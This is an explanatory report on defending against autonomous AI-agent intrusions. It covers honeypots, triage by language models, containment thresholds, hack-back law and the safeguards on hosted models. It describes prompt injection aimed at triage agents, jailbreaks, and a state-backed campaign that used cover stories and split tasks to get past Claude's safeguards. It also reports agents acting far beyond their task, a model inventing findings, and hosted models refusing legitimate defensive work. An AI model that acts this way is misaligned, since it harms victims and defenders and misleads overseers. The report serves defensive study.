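A honeypot is a fake system that a defender sets up to attract attackers. A smaller version, the honeytoken, is a fake credential or document that raises an alert when someone uses or opens it. Decoys largely avoid the base-rate problem because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch them, so their alerts are rare and nearly always deserve attention. An organisation that runs agents to search its own systems for weaknesses will have to tell its analysts which agents those are, because they will set off the decoys too.

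Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, built a honeypot to catch AI agents by adding two tests to Cowrie, an existing decoy that imitates a server's remote login. The first test hid instructions in the server's text to run a command that no person or ordinary bot would run. The second timed the replies, because a language model responds much faster than a person. A visitor that followed the instructions and answered at machine speed was almost certainly an AI agent.

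By early 2026, the honeypot had recorded over 21 million connection attempts. The researchers identified 14 possible AI agents, and both tests confirmed three of them. That is one confirmed agent for every seven million attempts, which suggested at the time that autonomous attackers existed but were very rare.

The result is a poor guide to how common they are now because it predates both the July intrusion and the ARTEX campaigns. A decoy login server on the open internet also mostly attracts bots that try every address, and a capable agent with a chosen target would have little reason to visit it. An agent that ignored the hidden instructions, or whose operator had told it to answer slowly, would have failed at least one of the tests.

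Decoys inside a network are more useful to most organisations, because an intruder who has got in has to look around. People fall for them easily. In the largest study Mittelsteadt and colleagues found, all 120 professional testers interacted extensively with the decoys on a network, even when warned about them. Fake credentials are especially hard to recognise, since the only way to test one is to use it.

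Persistence works against an attacker when some of the credentials on a network are fake. Suppose one in 50 is fake and an agent tries them at random. It has an 18% chance of having used a fake one after ten tries and an 87% chance after 100. The agent could reduce this risk by trying fewer credentials, but then it would lose much of the advantage of being tireless. According to *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026), OpenAI recommended honeytokens at the Black Hat security conference in August because an agent that suspects a trap has to slow down.

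Cox goes through eleven steps of the July attack and names a decoy that might have caught the agents at each one. Nobody has tested this by rerunning the attack with decoys in place, and Cox's company, Tracebit, sells them. Still, the argument is persuasive for one step. Tracebit can place a different fake credential in every container, the small isolated unit in which a program such as a Hugging Face worker runs. If the settings that leaked early on 11 July had included a fake credential, and the agents had tried it straight away, Hugging Face could have known that morning which worker was leaking, hours before the agents ran any commands there.

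Decoys have drawbacks. A realistic fake system can cost millions of dollars to build and run at scale, and if it shares credentials with real systems, it gives the attacker another way in. Attackers can also feed decoys false information. Palo Alto Networks reported a case in which attackers planted the web addresses of legitimate security companies in research honeypots, and other defenders then blocked those addresses. An organisation with a small team is better off starting with a few dozen fake credentials in sensible places than with a fake data centre.

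### How Hugging Face noticed the attack

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security data. The company says it discovered the intrusion by correlating these signals. The AI triage was only partly successful, however. In a passage that Cox quotes, Hugging Face admits that the system "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality and trigger the on-call team", which delayed the response.

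The agents' reconnaissance helps explain the failure. According to SANS, a security training organisation, it produced weak signals that each fell below the threshold for escalation. Evron adds that traditional detection systems are designed for one or two lines of attack, whereas these agents tried many at once. Fortune reports that most of their actions failed. These failed actions gave Hugging Face thousands of chances to notice the intruders, but also made the few successful ones harder to spot.

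The alert's rating mattered more than usual because it was a weekend. On a Tuesday afternoon, an analyst might have seen a medium-priority alert within the hour. Other organisations can easily test their weekend response by setting off a harmless simulated attack at three on a Sunday morning and timing how long someone takes to respond. A triage agent that reads alerts at any hour only shortens dwell time if it wakes someone when it judges an alert urgent.

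### Reconstructing 17,000 events

After detecting the intrusion, Hugging Face had to find out what the agents had done. While stopping the attack, its responders retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the outside sandbox that the agents had used as a base. They matched these with records from Hugging Face's workers and other systems, according to the timeline that Schneier quotes.

Analysis agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events. They rebuilt the timeline, extracted traces that could reveal the intruders elsewhere, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity, which had no real effect. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Evron's notes from the briefing give weeks, not days, as the time it would otherwise have taken. Both figures are estimates, since nobody did the work by hand for comparison, but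 reading 17,000 events at one a minute would take one analyst about seven 40-hour weeks.

The agents had split, encrypted and compressed much of what they sent, so ordinary searches missed most of it. noze reports that a simple scan of the logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets, and that the responders found the rest after working out the encryption key. If Hugging Face had relied on the first scan to decide which credentials to cancel, it would have missed three-quarters of the exposed ones. A company that can replace all its credentials at once, as Evron recommends, doesn't have to wait for a complete list.

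The responders ran the analysis on an open-weight model on Hugging Face's own machines because hosted models had refused the work. This also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The responders also used AI to build their own tools. Evron describes a shared display on which the team could annotate events together, and says quickly made tools like this were more useful than standard security products. He also advises budgeting for AI use during an incident, and mentions an estimate that the attackers' side of this incident cost $100,000.

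### Confident but wrong reconstructions

An analysis agent can produce a clear and detailed account of something that never happened. This was more likely in July because the logs contained agents' monologues, invented output and pieces of the test they were taking. SANS reports that Hugging Face's responders could not tell leftover test code from rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence on a machine. Hugging Face therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The SANS article and the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, which share an author, both advise rebuilding from clean copies instead of trying to retrace every step of a possibly imaginary attack.

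Real entries can also be misleading. One of Hugging Face's engineers told Fortune that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud services used the "dry run" setting, which simulates a command without carrying it out. An analysis agent that counted delete commands and ignored this setting would have reported serious damage where there was none.

Some errors lasted for weeks. Breached.company, a site that covers security incidents, later corrected its early reports that a single agent had been active over one weekend. Hugging Face also seems to have misread the agents' motive, because its logs recorded their actions well but were poor evidence of their reasons.

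The best safeguard is to check each important claim against a record that the attacker could not have written. Suppose the timeline includes a claim that an intruder copied a customer database, and the only source is one agent's message to another saying it had done so. The database's access log and the volume of traffic leaving the network would settle the question. In July, network records ruled out bulk copying from one internal database that the agents had read. The report should mark any claim that rests only on the attacker's words as unconfirmed.

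### Text written to mislead the triage agent

An attacker who knows that a language model reads the logs can plant text in them to mislead it. A file name or a field in a web request might describe the activity as an authorised test, or tell the model to rate the alert as harmless. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that prompt injection could manipulate triage in this way. This is more dangerous than an ordinary false negative, because an attacker who finds wording that works can add it to every step of the attack. The model would then misjudge all the alerts, and grouping them wouldn't help.

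Read-only access limits the damage but doesn't prevent a wrong verdict. The team can reduce that risk by requiring any reason for dismissing an alert to come from a source the attacker doesn't control. In the backup example, the agent could accept a maintenance record from the company's scheduling system, but never a comment in the suspicious file. Some alerts, such as the use of a fake credential, should go to a person whatever the agent concludes. The team can also put misleading notes into its simulated attacks to see whether they change the agent's verdicts.

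A triage agent can fail without an attacker's help. If its developers reward it for reducing alerts, it may learn to dismiss too many. Analysts may not notice, because the explanation for each verdict is also AI-generated and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Research that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite found that badly designed explanations can make analysts overconfident. Analysts should therefore open the linked log entries, at least for a random sample of dismissed alerts.

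### Preserving evidence

Evidence disappears quickly in an attack like this. The agents at Hugging Face worked from many short-lived sandboxes, and noze lists clean-up among the agents' activities on the last day. Defenders also erase whatever the intruder left on a machine when they rebuild it.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that while repairing its package store in July, OpenAI deleted the messages that agents had left there. Deleting them made sense because other agents could have used their contents. But such messages are also some of the best evidence of what the agents knew and planned, so responders should always copy them before deleting them.

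Responders can usually contain an attack and keep the evidence if they cut an affected machine off from the network but leave it running, copy its memory and disk, and only then rebuild it. With dozens of machines, a script has to do the copying. A machine that exists for only ten minutes will be gone before anyone can copy it, so its logs have to go, as they are written, to separate storage that the intruder can't alter. The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to confirm this week that they capture their own agents' activity in full, and to set rules for keeping evidence within the quarter.

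Anthropic recommends using a model during an incident to take notes, timestamp evidence as the team collects it, and draft the final report. It calls this the least glamorous use of advanced models in security, but probably the one with the highest impact. People still decide what to shut down and whom to tell. The model's summaries can contain mistakes, so the team should keep the original files alongside them.

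### Blaming AI, and blaming the right AI

Signs of AI in the logs could lead a victim to blame an autonomous agent for an attack carried out by a person. A criminal using AI-written scripts leaves some of the same traces, and one who wanted to avoid suspicion could plant more. A victim that made this mistake might spend its time looking for a company with a runaway agent while the criminal prepared another attack.

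Hugging Face avoided that mistake. It correctly attributed the intrusion to autonomous agents before it knew whose they were. It suggested that the agents ran on either a hosted model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight model without restrictions. Neither was right, because the agents belonged to a developer that was testing them.

According to Willison, OpenAI made the connection only when Hugging Face said it had already cancelled the credentials OpenAI was asking about, because the intruders had used them. A victim that suspects an AI agent should therefore keep a list of the credentials, addresses and system names the intruder used, in a form it can safely send to AI developers and cloud companies. Those companies can search their own records for a match, which is much stronger evidence than the attacker's style.

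## Containing the attack: what to automate, what to leave to people, and whether to strike back

A victim usually has to start containing an attack before it knows who is behind it, and often before it is sure there is an attack at all. It has to keep the intruder from reaching more systems without causing its own outage by doing too much. The right response depends on how likely the attack is to be real, how much harm a mistaken action would do, and how much harm the intruder could do before a person decides.

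### From extra logging to shutting down a service

| Action | What legitimate users notice | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra logging | Nothing | Turn it off |
| Cancelling a session | One user has to log in again | The user logs in |
| Rotating a credential (replacing it and cancelling the old one) | Programs that still use the old one stop working | Give those programs the new one |
| Isolating a machine | Everything that relies on it stops | Reconnect it and redo the interrupted work |
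| Shutting down a service | Every customer loses it | Restart it, which may take hours |
| Acting on someone else's system | Unknown | Often impossible |

The order is only rough. Rotating a credential that 200 programs share can cause more disruption than isolating a spare laptop.

The mildest action is also no use if it doesn't block the intruder's next step. For example, cancelling the session of the backup account that logged in from a web server at 03:12 achieves little, because an intruder with the password can log in again a second later. The team has to change the password and deal with the web server too. The team can often isolate a machine partly, for instance by blocking the web server's connections to internal systems while it continues to serve customers.

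### Who should make the decision

Anthropic wants people to make the decisions about containment, disclosure and what to tell customers. It wants models to keep the records, so that note-taking doesn't delay those decisions.

OpenAI has gone further on its own network, where Brockman writes that it is increasingly connecting its detections to "bounded automated responses" while people keep the decisions with the greatest impact. He doesn't list the responses or give their error rate. He is more cautious in advising other organisations, which he says should start with an agent that reviews alerts staff have already resolved. The last step he describes is letting the agent close some narrowly defined false alarms. Success at that is limited evidence that an agent can be trusted to isolate servers, because the mistakes have different consequences.

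Some security practitioners want containment to be fully automatic. They argue that people can't keep up with an attacker who may need less than three hours, especially at night. Microsoft's Defender products can already isolate a device or disable an account without waiting for approval. The weekend alert that woke nobody at Hugging Face is weaker support for this view than it seems. The triage system had rated the alert too low, so an automatic response that relied on the same rating would probably have done nothing either.

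People also make poor containment decisions. On 27 June, OpenAI traced an alert to agents that were using its package store to reach other parts of its network, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents had gained administrator access the day before and kept it for another week.

The positions differ less than they seem to, because people can make containment decisions in advance. If people set the rule "isolate any dataset worker that uses a fake credential", the decision is theirs even if software carries it out on a Sunday morning. When the right response depends on facts that no rule covers, such as a hospital being halfway through moving its patient records, a person should decide during the attack.

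### A threshold for acting at once

A simple calculation can help to decide which actions to automate. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *L* the extra harm from waiting for a person. Acting at once wastes *C* if the alarm is false, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Waiting costs *L* if the attack is real, so the expected cost is *p* × *L*. The organisation should act at once if

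*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose isolating a server by mistake costs $20,000 in lost orders and restarting, and an intruder would do $380,000 of extra damage in the eight hours before anyone starts work. The threshold for isolating the server automatically is then a 5% chance that the intrusion is real, or 20,000 / (20,000 + 380,000).

In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts a day, only 2.4% of the alerts that the triage agent escalated were real, so a single escalation would not justify isolating the server. An escalation would justify it at the strict setting, where 18% were real, or after the team grouped alerts by machine, when about half the cases were real.

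*C* and *L* are hard to estimate, but rough figures are often enough. If *L* were anywhere between $100,000 and $1 million, the threshold would be between 17% and 2%, so an alert with a 50% chance of being real would exceed it in every case. The probability needs more care and should come from a record of how often similar alerts proved real, because a model's stated confidence may be badly wrong.

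The table shows how the threshold changes with the circumstances.

| Situation | *C* | *L* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody available for eight hours | $20,000 | $380,000 | 5% |
| Someone responds within 15 minutes | $20,000 | About $12,000 | 63% |
| Isolation ruins a production batch worth $200,000 | $220,000 | $380,000 | 37% |
| The same, but a person could have saved the batch | $220,000 | $180,000 | 55% |

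An alert that has a 20% chance of being real should go to a responder who is 15 minutes away, but it should trigger automatic isolation if nobody is on call. This calculation assumes that damage builds up evenly, at $47,500 an hour. Real damage comes in jumps, for instance when an intruder finds an administrator's key, so even a 15-minute delay may be expensive. The calculation also assumes that a mistaken isolation costs a fixed $20,000. If the cost grows with every hour the isolation lasts, a faster responder reduces both *C* and *L*, and the threshold moves less.

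Irreversible actions need stronger evidence. Ruining the batch adds $200,000 to the cost of a false alarm, which raises the threshold to 37%. That figure assumes a person would also have had to isolate the machine in a real attack. If the person could have stopped the intruder and saved the batch, acting at once wastes $200,000 in a real attack too, so the benefit of speed falls to $180,000 and the threshold rises to 55%. If the avoidable loss were greater than *L*, no probability would justify automatic action.

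### Attackers who set off false alarms on purpose

The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt. Suppose an organisation gets 100 alerts of one kind a month, ten of them real, and isolates a server each time. An attacker who notices this can set off 300 more, and isolating a server for each of those would cost $6 million. The share of real alerts would also drop to ten in 400, or 2.5%, so by its own rule the organisation should stop acting automatically, which would give a genuine intruder the full eight hours.

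No threshold solves this problem, so it helps more to base automatic actions on evidence that is hard to fake. The use of a decoy credential stored on an internal server is better evidence than a suspicious web request, because anyone on the internet can send the request but only someone already inside can use the credential. Even so, an intruder who recognises the decoy might deliberately use it from a machine the company can't do without, to trigger the automatic action against that machine.

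A cap on automatic isolation limits the damage. The software might isolate up to three important servers an hour, then have to ask a person before isolating more. The cap should be much higher for interchangeable machines. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's workers, so a limit of three would have left most of them connected. Disconnecting all the workers at once would still have stopped the service they provided, so that decision should be treated like any other decision to shut down a service.

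### Decisions to make before an attack

Anthropic argues that a two-week approval process for changes is a security risk, and slow approval creates the same problem in emergency containment. Organisations should decide in advance who may take a service offline, rotate a credential or block a network path, and how fast. A medium-sized online shop might agree on the following.

| Action | Who may order it | Time limit | If nobody answers |
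|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a session or isolate a staff laptop | Detection software, under written rules | Seconds | Does not arise |
| Isolate a production server | On-call engineer | 10 minutes | Software isolates it |
| Rotate a widely shared credential | Security lead | 30 minutes | On-call engineer decides |
| Take the shop offline | Head of operations | 30 minutes | On-call engineer decides |
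| Tell customers | Chief executive, with a lawyer | Same day | Deputy decides |
| Touch a system outside the company | Nobody | None | Ask its owner or the police |

The last column matters most because without it, an unanswered phone call means that the intruder carries on. Engineers also need to know that nobody will punish them for taking the shop offline over a false alarm, or they will hesitate. The people in the table need a way to communicate that the intruder can't monitor. During the July intrusion, agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging service, which would have made it unsafe for discussing which machines to isolate next.

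Companies usually practise with a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imaginary attack. Anthropic recommends a version with five incidents, which also tests whether the company has enough people to make the decisions.

Suppose each incident requires four containment decisions, and each decision takes the head of operations 45 minutes. One incident takes three hours of their time, and five take 15 hours. If all five peak on the same day, some of the attackers will have finished before anyone decides how to respond. The company might therefore let deputies make more of the decisions, or let software isolate more kinds of machine.

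The organisers can make the exercise harder by declaring one of the decision-makers unreachable. They can also make one of the five incidents a false alarm, to see whether the team shuts down a healthy service. Talking through the incidents doesn't show whether the controls work, so the staff should also isolate a real test server and time how long they take to reconnect it.

### Keeping a defending agent within its authority

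An agent that can contain attacks can also cause outages, as some defending agents did on the simulated networks. An instruction such as "stop the intruder" has no obvious limit, so an agent might disable every account, or trace the intruder's connection to another company's server and try to shut that server down. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by pursuing a narrow goal across systems nobody had told them to touch.

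Giving the agent a short list of possible requests is safer than giving it an administrator's account. If it requests the isolation of a server, a separate program without a language model checks that the server is on the approved list, that the hourly cap allows another isolation and that staff have a tested way to reconnect it. If these checks pass, the program isolates the server, records the agent's reasons and pages a person. The agent can't change the list or the cap. If an attacker manipulates the agent with planted text, the worst it can do is request actions that the organisation has already judged tolerable.

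The agent should also have no network route to the attacker's machines, since a written instruction not to strike back would be a weak barrier. The program that carries out the requests needs strong protection too, because an intruder could take it over, as attackers did with the management tool on the simulated company network, and use it to isolate the defenders.

### Deceiving or disabling an attacking agent

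Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes a traditional "hack back" as a victim retaliating by breaking into the attacker's systems. People now also use the term for measures inside the victim's own network that make an attack harder and more expensive. Another Lawfare article separates the two by whose network is involved. Companies can lawfully monitor and block malicious traffic on their own networks, while offensive operations typically take place on someone else's.

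On its own machines, a defender has considerable freedom to deceive. Besides setting decoys, it can plant text for an attacking agent to read, such as a note saying that the task is complete or directions to a large collection of worthless files. This defensive use of prompt injection is unreliable. The defender rarely knows which model it faces, so it can't test the wording beforehand, though it can practise on its own copy if the attacker is using a known open-weight model. The text must also be somewhere the intruder will look, and the defender's own agents may find it first. A plain warning would probably have achieved little in July, because the agents had already recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

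Disabling the agent is riskier, because text that persuades it to delete files or stop programs may affect whatever machine it is using, which could belong to another victim. Beacons, which defenders hide in files so that a stolen copy reveals its location, raise a similar question. In Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*, the national security lawyer John Carlin puts beacons in a "grayer area" but says that using one to cause damage looks more like traditional hacking back. The same reasoning seems to apply to planted text. A defender can ask an intruding agent to stop, or waste its time, but should not try to make it run destructive commands.

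### What the law allows

In the US, the main obstacle to hacking back is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against breaking into computers. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* gives the prevailing view that private parties may not hack back at all. Crowell's *License to Hack* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, adds that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also ruled out offensive operations by companies, such as flooding an attacker with traffic.

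Other countries have similar laws. In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly access a computer without authorisation, and as passed it has no exception for victims pursuing an intruder. An American company that broke into a server in London could therefore face prosecution in both countries. Mondaq's *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* points out that US state laws are a further risk.

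The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, allows vetted American companies to spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups' systems on the government's behalf. The programme's two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve any operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would count as a use of force under international law. If a company finds that it has unintentionally targeted an American or a system in the US, it must stop and report this immediately. The departments may require each company to deposit at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.

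The directors had 60 days to write the detailed procedures. In August, ComplexDiscovery, a site that covers legal technology, reported that the programme was not yet publicly operational and that its legal basis was untested. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* asks how companies would be protected from liability if an approved operation damaged an uninvolved party's systems, and how foreign law would apply.

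Even a working programme would do little for a victim during an attack, because a three-hour intrusion could easily be over before the directors had read the proposal. Most victims won't belong to the programme, although they can pass what they know to a company that does. The programme is better suited to disrupting a criminal group that keeps using the same servers. The memorandum tells officials to assume that a foreign group is not part of a government or wholly under its direction unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This assumption makes operations easier to approve, but it also creates a risk that a company will attack a foreign intelligence service by mistake.

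Under the ban, a victim can still interrupt a data theft by blocking the transfer at her own firewall or disconnecting the server. Some critics nonetheless think the ban leaves victims helpless. The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Policy Failure Congress Refuses to Address* describes a hospital security chief watching stolen data leave her network, and argues that she may record the theft and call the FBI but commits a federal crime if she reaches one machine further to interrupt the transfer. This understates her options, though she can't lawfully delete a copy that has already left. That is a real loss, but she would seldom know whether she had found the only copy.

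The police can do more, with a court's permission. In 2021, the FBI used a warrant to remove malicious programs from hundreds of privately owned American computers.

### Whom Hugging Face might have hit

The July attack passed through so many outsiders' systems that a counterattack would almost certainly have harmed one of them. The table is based on OpenAI's account of the agents' routes.

| What a defender might have traced | Whose it was |
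|---|---|
| The outside base from which agents ran the campaign | A customer of the cloud company Modal |
| Accounts the agents used on Hugging Face's site | Users whose credentials had leaked |
| A request for data from a compromised worker | A website-screenshot service, whose browser made the request |
| The web page that instructed that browser | A public tool for testing web requests |
| The file from which compromised workers took commands | A public dataset on Hugging Face's own site |
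| A malicious package sent to OpenAI's package store | An account with an outside storage provider |

The base would have been the most tempting target for a counterattack. According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, the customer had designed the application to run code submitted by anyone on the internet. Destroying the base would have damaged the customer's work and interrupted the agents, but the agents were running on OpenAI's machines and could have looked for another base.

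It might also have destroyed the agents' logs, which Hugging Face needed for its reconstruction. It is unclear from the summary Schneier quotes how the company got them. If Modal or its customer handed them over, this was ordinary cooperation. If Hugging Face's staff went in through the application, the legal position is less clear, because although the application accepted code from anyone, its owner presumably had not intended it to be used this way.

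The threshold calculation uses the probability that the target belongs to the attacker, so near-certainty about an attack doesn't justify a counterattack. Suppose that wrecking an innocent company's server would cost $500,000, while disabling a real attacker's server would prevent only $50,000 of harm because the agents would soon move elsewhere. The defender would need to be about 91% sure (500,000 / 550,000) that the server was the attacker's. Hugging Face could be almost certain that it was under attack, yet every outside machine and account in the table belonged to someone other than the attacker.

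Correctly guessing the technology would not have been enough either. Schneier asks readers to imagine that the agents had run on a Chinese company's model, and predicts an international crisis. A victim that wrongly blamed a Chinese company and struck back could provoke the same crisis. The August programme would not have covered a strike on the real source, OpenAI, because it is neither foreign nor a criminal group.

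Hugging Face had lawful ways to get most of the benefit of striking back. It could ask Modal to stop the customer's application. For this reason, any organisation should keep emergency contacts for the large cloud companies next to its list of who may authorise what. Hugging Face also owned the agents' main command channel, a dataset that compromised workers checked for new commands every five seconds. It could cut them off by saving a copy of the dataset and taking it down.

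## Blocking attackers on hosted models without locking out defenders

An attacker whose agents use a hosted model sends every request through the developer's servers. The developer can therefore see what no single victim can, such as the operator's instructions and the other targets, and can cut the attacker off. But people investigating an attack send hosted models much of the same material, and in July the developers' controls blocked Hugging Face's responders.

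### What each control catches and misses

Developers can rarely tell from a request why someone is making it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to fix the flaws or from someone planning to exploit them. Developers therefore combine several controls.

| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
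|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Openly harmful requests, such as stealing passwords | Requests with a convincing cover story |
| Classifiers that check each request | Known signs of abuse, even where the model would have complied | Attacks split into harmless-looking parts |
| Patterns across an account | Split tasks and unusual volume | Work spread over several accounts or developers |
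| Identity checks | Anonymous users, and banned ones who return | Attackers using a customer's stolen credentials |
| Bans | Further use of that account | The attacker's next account, and access already gained to victims |
| Warnings to victims | Intrusions the victim has not noticed | Attacks that finish before the developer investigates |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 83%. Real attempts are not independent, and a long run of refused requests gives the developer a reason to look at the account.

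An attack split across several requests is harder to counter. Suppose an operator tells the model that they work for a security firm and are testing a client's network. They ask which services are running at an address, then whether some logins still work, then for a summary of a customer table. A genuine tester might ask for any of these, so a classifier that sees one request at a time has little basis for flagging them. Only the account's history shows that the operator is testing 30 unrelated organisations at once.

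Judging whole accounts can hurt defenders, because one mistake can affect everything they do. In early 2026 OpenAI planned to move most of its checks from accounts to single requests, so that fewer legitimate users would need special approval. By September it was also making Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered high-risk, and monitoring more of those accounts' activity. OpenAI probably needs to check both accounts and requests, since single-request checks miss tasks split across several requests.

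### How Anthropic found GTG-1002

The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 used this method. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

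People chose the targets. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate agents running on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without showing the agents the wider plan. The attacks mostly used ordinary open-source tools for security testing.

The agents waited for a person's approval before exploiting a flaw, using stolen credentials to go further, or settling which data to take. In one example, they spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes on the review. In another, they worked through a database for two to six hours, with five to twenty minutes of review. They also kept detailed notes, so operators could resume after a break or hand a compromised network to another team. The operators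 had to check the results because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work.

The cover story worked for long enough for the group to launch the campaign. At the campaign's peak, the group was sending several requests a second. Anthropic says it eventually detected the sustained activity, but doesn't describe the signal. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It used Claude to analyse the data. Afterwards, it improved its classifiers and began building an early-warning system for autonomous attacks.

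A warning that takes ten days comes too late to stop a three-hour intrusion, but it is still useful against spies, who often stay in a network. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had passed its access to other teams for long-term use, and banning the group's accounts would not have removed that access. Companies should publish a security contact address that someone checks at weekends, so that warnings reach a person who can act on them.

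### Doubts about the 80 to 90% figure

Anthropic estimated the agents' share of the work from the pace of activity, the number of requests and the patterns in them, but did not publish the calculation. As a rough check, the agents did between 86% and 99% of the work in Anthropic's two examples, measured by time, which is broadly in line with the estimate. However, Anthropic chose the examples, and a person made the most important decision in each.

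Outside researchers were sceptical. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refuses to believe that attackers can get models to do things nobody else can. In heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card dismisses Anthropic's report as marketing. Kevin Beaumont, another researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (the addresses, file fingerprints and other traces defenders use to check their own systems).

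Beaumont's objection was the most practical, because without those traces a victim that Anthropic had missed could not recognise the attack, and outsiders could not test the company's account. Anthropic has since changed its practice. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes indicators for several groups. Tentler's objection is weaker, because anyone can invent a job title and break a task into pieces.

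According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, researchers had found that agents could not yet perform multi-step tasks without human input. The July intrusion showed that they now can, but it is not evidence of how much GTG-1002's agents did alone ten months earlier. Anthropic has the conversations that could show this.

### Which requests mark the most dangerous accounts

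In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's investigators studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, looking for signs that would help them find the next such group. They matched 13,873 observed actions to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue in an interactive map called the LLM ATT&CK Navigator, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

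The score adds up how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but not yet found a victim, and a developer wants to catch that person early.

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks, and 560 (67%) used it to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as good a marker of high risk. Extracting stored credentials from a compromised machine was also several times more common among the highest-risk accounts than among all accounts.

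Some signs that investigators traditionally rely on were much less informative. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of 0.27 with its risk score, so it explained only about 7% of the variation in scores. Technical skill was only slightly more informative. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more. The group differed from them in using software that linked its techniques into one operation.

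The scoring gives lateral movement one of its highest weights, which partly explains the study's result for that activity. The study also covers only people Anthropic caught. It is most useful for deciding which accounts to investigate first. A filter for lateral movement alone would have missed 778 of the 832 accounts and blocked professional testers who had their client's permission.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. But they also saw more people of low and medium skill using models inside networks they had already entered.

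### Attackers who use a customer's account

Identity checks don't stop an attacker who uses the credential of someone who passed them. In spring 2026, according to Anthropic, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a hosted model. The attacker switched between keys so the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. In another case, criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

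A third group stole keys from an AI vendor and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed.

When a developer detects this kind of misuse, it appears to come from a paying customer. Banning that customer stops the attacker but may also shut down an innocent company's product. If the customer has given each program its own key, the developer can do less damage by cancelling only the misused one. Customers should also set spending limits and alerts for unusual use. Anthropic advises them to protect these keys as carefully as their production credentials.

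Developers see even less when customers use a model through another company's platform or under an agreement that the developer will keep no data. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company may restrict its more permissive models in both situations.

### Why hosted models refused Hugging Face

Hugging Face's responders first tried to reconstruct the attack with leading commercial models. This required submitting large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the agents' control channels. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The responders then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

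Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it shared its experience with the providers. It did not name the providers or say how many requests were blocked.

Other defenders had the same trouble. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that earlier GPT models had sometimes refused questions from OpenAI's own security partners. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described high refusal rates across the leading models. These are users' reports. Measuring the rate of false refusals would require giving each model a large set of genuine defensive requests and counting how many it blocked. Even a modest rate could be serious during an attack, because a responder who spends two hours rewording requests has used up most of the time the fastest intruders need.

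### Choosing, testing and installing a model in advance

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. An organisation could do this in five steps:

1. List the jobs the model must do, such as decoding scripts and building a timeline, and choose two or three open-weight models that fit the available machines.
2. Give each model the logs of an old incident or a simulated attack, with the attack commands left in. Count its refusals, compare its timeline with the known one, and check whether planted text misleads it.
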